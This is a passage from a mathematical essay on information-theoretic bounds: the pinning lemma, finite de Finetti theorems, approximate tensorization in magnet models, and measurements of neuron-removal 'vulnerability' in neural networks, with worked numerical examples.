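Some of the variables can serve as a latent that makes typical pairs nearly independent. By the pinning lemma, it is enough to reveal, or pin, the values of a small random set of variables whose size does not depend on n. Montanari (2007), in *Estimating Random Variables from Random Sparse Observations*, proved a version that reveals each variable with the same small probability. Raghavendra and Tan (2011), in *Approximating CSPs with Global Cardinality Constraints Using SDP Hierarchies*, instead reveal randomly chosen variables one at a time.

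Suppose each variable takes at most k values. Then, for some t smaller than (log₂ k)/ε, conditioning on t variables chosen at random leaves two other randomly chosen variables with at most ε bits of mutual information on average.

To prove this, shuffle the variables and reveal them one by one. Let h(t) be the entropy of the next variable given the t already revealed, averaged over all shuffles. Revealing one more variable lowers the average entropy of those still hidden by exactly the information that it shares with them:

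h(t) − h(t+1) = average of I(Xᵢ;Xⱼ | the t pinned variables).

The first T of these differences sum to h(0) − h(T), because all the other terms cancel, and this sum is at most log₂ k. So at least one of the T differences is at most (log₂ k)/T. Setting T to (log₂ k)/ε, rounded up, gives the lemma. n matters only because there must be at least T + 1 variables to shuffle.

For example, a pixel in an 8-bit greyscale image has 256 possible values and so at most 8 bits of entropy. To bring the average down to 0.01 bits, we need to pin at most about 8/0.01 = 800 pixels, whatever the size of the image. In a 12-megapixel photograph, that is one pixel in 15,000.

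Pinning more variables is not always better. If a thousand coins always show an even number of heads, typical pairs are independent until we have pinned 998 of the coins. The last two then determine each other. But the average of the T differences is also at most (log₂ k)/T, so we can choose t at random between 0 and T − 1. A particular draw may turn out badly, but at least half of all draws leave an average of at most 2ε.

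The number of pinned variables can't be much lower in general. Suppose an image consists of 400 equal tiles, each a single shade of grey chosen at random from 256. Two random pixels are in the same tile with probability 1/400. If they are, they share 8 bits of information, so the average is 0.02 bits. To halve this average, we need to pin a pixel in half of the tiles, which takes 200 pixels if we choose them carefully and about 277 if we choose them at random. These numbers don't depend on the size of the image.

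Montanari was interested in recovering hidden variables from noisy observations, as in decoding a garbled message. At certain noise levels, the hidden variables remain strongly correlated given the observations, and revealing a small random fraction of the hidden variables removes the correlation between typical pairs. Raghavendra and Tan wanted to divide a network's nodes into two equal halves with as many links as possible between them. Their algorithm assigns nodes at random, with probabilities that balance the halves on average, but correlations between the nodes could make the actual split very uneven. Pinning some nodes first keeps the split nearly even. The algorithm achieves about 85% of the best possible number of links, compared with 70% for earlier methods. *Parallel Sampling via Counting* (2024) uses a variant of the lemma for sampling, because an algorithm can draw nearly independent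 variables all at once.

For variables with the values +1 and −1, researchers often measure dependence by covariance, the average of the product minus the product of the averages. The lemma and Pinsker's inequality together imply that pinning at most about 1.4/c² variables brings the average size of the covariance down to c. Allen, O'Donnell and Zhou conjectured that a multiple of 1/c would be enough. *Mean-field approximation, convex hierarchies, and the optimality of correlation rounding* (Jain, Koehler and Risteski, 2018) refuted this with the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of a magnet, in which every pair of atoms interacts with a random strength. In that model, the number of pinned atoms must grow in proportion to 1/c², even with the best choice of atoms.

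Pinned variables usually make a poor natural latent because the lemma provides a form of mediation but no redundancy. For example, the values of 800 pixels can contain 6,400 bits, and no other pixel determines them.

### Exceptional pairs and larger groups

The average over all pairs can be small even when many pairs are still strongly dependent. A 12-megapixel image has 72 trillion pairs of pixels, but only about 24 million pairs of direct neighbours. If every pixel still shared three bits with each of its neighbours after the pinning, those pairs would add only about a millionth of a bit to the average.

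The lemma also allows strong dependence among three or more variables. If we toss ten fair coins and record, for each non-empty set of them, whether the number of heads is even, we get 1,023 binary variables. Any two of these are independent, so the average for pairs is zero before we pin anything. But the ten coins determine all 1,023 variables, whose total correlation is therefore 1,013 bits. The matching coins X, Y and Z are the smallest case, with two coins and three variables.

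A typical triple in this example is also independent, because the third variable depends on the first two only once in 1,021 triples. In general, we can control typical groups of m variables by pinning more. Their total correlation given t pinned variables is, on average,

[h(t) − h(t+1)] + [h(t) − h(t+2)] + … + [h(t) − h(t+m−1)].

If we add this up for t from 0 to T − 1, the terms again cancel, and at most 1 + 2 + … + (m − 1) = m(m−1)/2 multiples of log₂ k remain. So for some t smaller than T,

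average total correlation of m variables ≤ m(m−1)/2 · (log₂ k)/T.

Jain and colleagues give a slightly weaker version, with m² in place of m(m−1)/2. With the m(m−1)/2 version, 8-bit pixels and a target of 0.01 bits, typical triples require up to 2,400 pinned pixels, typical groups of ten up to 36,000, and typical groups of a hundred up to four million, a third of the photograph. The bound is therefore of little use for groups that make up a large share of the variables, and groups of any size can still be exceptions.

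Montanari had already proved that typical groups of a fixed size become nearly independent, but his bound on the differences in probability contains the factor (k+1)ᵐ. For three 8-bit pixels, this factor is about 17 million. The entropy argument replaces it with the logarithm of k.

### Interchangeable variables

All pairs of exchangeable variables have the same distribution, so no pair can be exceptional. Variables are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same however we reorder them. Rolls of a biased die are exchangeable, but pixels in a photograph are not, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other more than distant ones do.

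In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of binary variables behaves like flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The bias is then a latent with no mediation error. This result can fail for finitely many variables. For example, if we draw both balls from an urn containing one red and one black ball, the draws are exchangeable but always differ, whereas independent draws with the same chance of red would sometimes match.

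Finite de Finetti theorems show that the result nearly holds for any m of the n variables if m is small compared with n. The error in these theorems is the KL divergence from the actual distribution of the m variables to a mixture in which they are independent draws given the latent. This divergence is at most the mediation error of the m variables.

In *An Information-Theoretic Proof of a Finite de Finetti Theorem*, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2021) used the proportion of ones among all n binary variables as the latent variable and showed that the error is at most 5m² ln n/(n − m) nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). They proved a version for all finite alphabets in *Information in probability* (2022).

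Berta, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2023), in *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems*, obtained a better bound with the same cancelling sum as in the pinning lemma. Their latent consists of some of the other variables. Since all groups of m variables have the same distribution, a bound for typical groups holds for every group. The largest possible T is n − m + 1, so the error is at most

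m(m−1)/(2(n−m+1)) · log₂ k bits.

For fixed m and k, this shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

A different latent makes it possible to remove the alphabet size. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, use a tally of how often each value occurs among the n variables. Given the tally, observing m variables is like drawing m balls from an urn without putting any back, where each colour stands for a value. Treating the variables as independent is like returning each ball before the next draw. By an older result of Stam, the KL divergence between these two ways of drawing is at most

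(k−1) · m(m−1)/(2(n−1)(n−m+1))

in natural units. For a fixed alphabet, this shrinks in proportion to 1/n². But an urn with n balls has at most n colours, so we can always replace k − 1 by n − 1, which cancels. The result is m(m−1)/(2(n−m+1)), with no dependence on k, and it holds even for continuous variables.

The table compares the bounds for ten variables out of 10,000, converted to bits.

| Bound in natural units | 2 values | 256 values | A million values |
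| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5m² ln n/(n−m) | 0.67 | – | – |
| m(m−1) ln k/(2(n−m+1)) | 0.0045 | 0.036 | 0.090 |
| (k−1) m(m−1)/(2(n−1)(n−m+1)) | 0.00000065 | 0.00017 | 0.65 |
| m(m−1)/(2(n−m+1)) | 0.0065 | 0.0065 | 0.0065 |

The bound without k is close to the best possible. Suppose we deal five cards from a shuffled pack of 52. No two cards are the same, but independent draws would sometimes repeat a card. Gavalakis and colleagues cite a proof by Song, Attiah and Yu that gives the smallest possible error for any mixture of independent, identically distributed draws. In this example, the smallest possible error is 0.286 bits and the bound is 0.301 bits.

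These theorems do not imply that the joint error of all n variables is small. If we know that exactly 500 of 1,000 exchangeable coins came up heads, any ten of the coins have a total correlation of at most 0.00007 bits, but all 1,000 together have 5.3 bits.

The tally also fails the redundancy condition. If we flip a coin many times, and its bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, knowing all but one of the flips leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the exact number of heads. As with the median of the flips, we would need a coarser summary to get a natural latent.

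### Weakly interacting variables

Under a different assumption, errors in single variables do control the joint error. Suppose Q is a model of n variables and P is their true distribution. For each variable, we can check how well Q predicts it from all the others. Caputo, Menz and Tetali (2014), in *Approximate tensorization of entropy at high temperature*, study models for which some constant C satisfies

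D(P‖Q) ≤ C · Σᵢ D( P(Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ) ‖ Q(Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ) )

for every distribution P. Each term on the right is the local error of one variable, averaged over the values of the others under P. If C does not depend on n, the joint error per variable is at most C times the average local error, however many variables there are.

*Concentration without Independence via Information Measures* (2023) notes that the inequality holds with C = 1 when the variables are independent under Q. If Q also has the same single-variable marginals as P, the local errors are I(Xᵢ;X₋ᵢ) and the joint error is the total correlation. The inequality is then the joint independence rule again, so a constant C keeps the error per variable small but not the total error.

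The inequality is more useful for models with interactions, but strong interactions can make it fail. Let Q be the distribution of card orders in a well-shuffled 52-card pack, and let P be the distribution that always gives the factory order. Under either distribution, the positions of any 51 cards determine the position of the last one. All the local errors are therefore zero, but the joint error is 226 bits, so the inequality fails for every finite C. *Concentration inequalities for bounded functionals via generalized log-Sobolev inequalities* (2018) uses random permutations like this one to show that the property requires weak dependence.

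Caputo and colleagues give a sufficient condition for models built from interactions between pairs of variables. The condition is that the combined strength of the interactions involving any one variable stays below a fixed limit. C then depends on that combined strength, but not on n, on the alphabet size, or on the distributions the variables would have without the interactions.

An example is the Ising model, a simple magnet in which each atom points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. A parameter β sets how strong this tendency is. On a square grid with β = 0.01, the condition gives C = 2.1 for a grid of any size. In a million-atom grid, the joint error is therefore at most 0.0021 bits if the local errors average a billionth of a bit, and at most 2,100 bits if they average a thousandth of a bit.

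The interactions in this example are very weak. An atom points up only 52% of the time even when all four of its neighbours do. The condition fails once this figure passes about 54%. Caputo and colleagues say that such limits are generally far from the best possible, and that other methods cover stronger interactions on regular grids. *Higher order concentration for functions of weakly dependent random variables* (2018) presents a related theorem by Katalin Marton for variables that take finitely many values. It collects the variables' influences on each other in a matrix A, and its bound contains the factor 1/(1 − ‖A‖)², where ‖A‖ is the norm of the matrix. The bound therefore grows without limit as ‖A‖ approaches 1.

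Some limit on the interactions is unavoidable. In the Curie–Weiss model, every atom interacts equally with every other, with strength β/n. The condition of Caputo and colleagues holds for large n if β is below 1/12 (they print 0.1, which is slightly too high). From β = 1 upwards, no constant independent of n exists. Above β = 1, the magnet has two stable states, with most atoms up or most atoms down. In either state, each atom is easy to predict from the others, so a mistake about which state is more likely adds very little to the local errors.

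But the atoms of the Curie–Weiss model are exchangeable, so the finite de Finetti bounds apply at any β. Given how many of 10,000 atoms point up, any ten of them have a total correlation of less than a millionth of a bit.

### Measurements in neural networks

No one appears to have published measurements of the mediation or redundancy errors of natural latents in neural-network inputs or activations in 2025 or 2026. The closest work is by Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, who measured how much information about a target Y disappears when one neuron is missing. They add up these losses and divide by the total information to get the "degree of vulnerability":

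Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Y|X₋ᵢ) / I(X;Y).

The numerator is the sum that appears in the leave-one-out bound when Λ is a constant and Λ′ is Y. They did not measure the total correlation of the neurons given Y, which would be the mediation error.

The first experiment used small networks that classify handwritten digits with about 95.5% accuracy. It covered three layers of five neurons each, with Y as the correct digit. Vulnerability fell during training in every layer and in all ten runs. Silencing one random neuron of a layer at each training step reduced that layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold, with almost no effect on accuracy. In networks trained this way, disabling a single neuron after training lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the ordinary networks.

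Gutknecht and colleagues also analysed magnetic recordings of brain activity from 54 healthy adults. For each of 62 brain regions, they estimated how much the past activity of the other 61 helps to predict its future activity. The average degree of vulnerability was 0.55, so leaving out one source region removed about 0.9% of the information on average, but the 61 losses added up to more than half of it.

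Their largest network compresses and reconstructs photographs of faces, with up to 2,048 units in a layer. When its narrowest layer had 128 units, vulnerability was zero in every layer, up to numerical error. This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it may seem, because the target was the input image and the calculation used only the training images, so the units only had to distinguish those images from each other. A small fraction of the units may be enough for that, in which case removing any one unit would lose no information about which image was the input.
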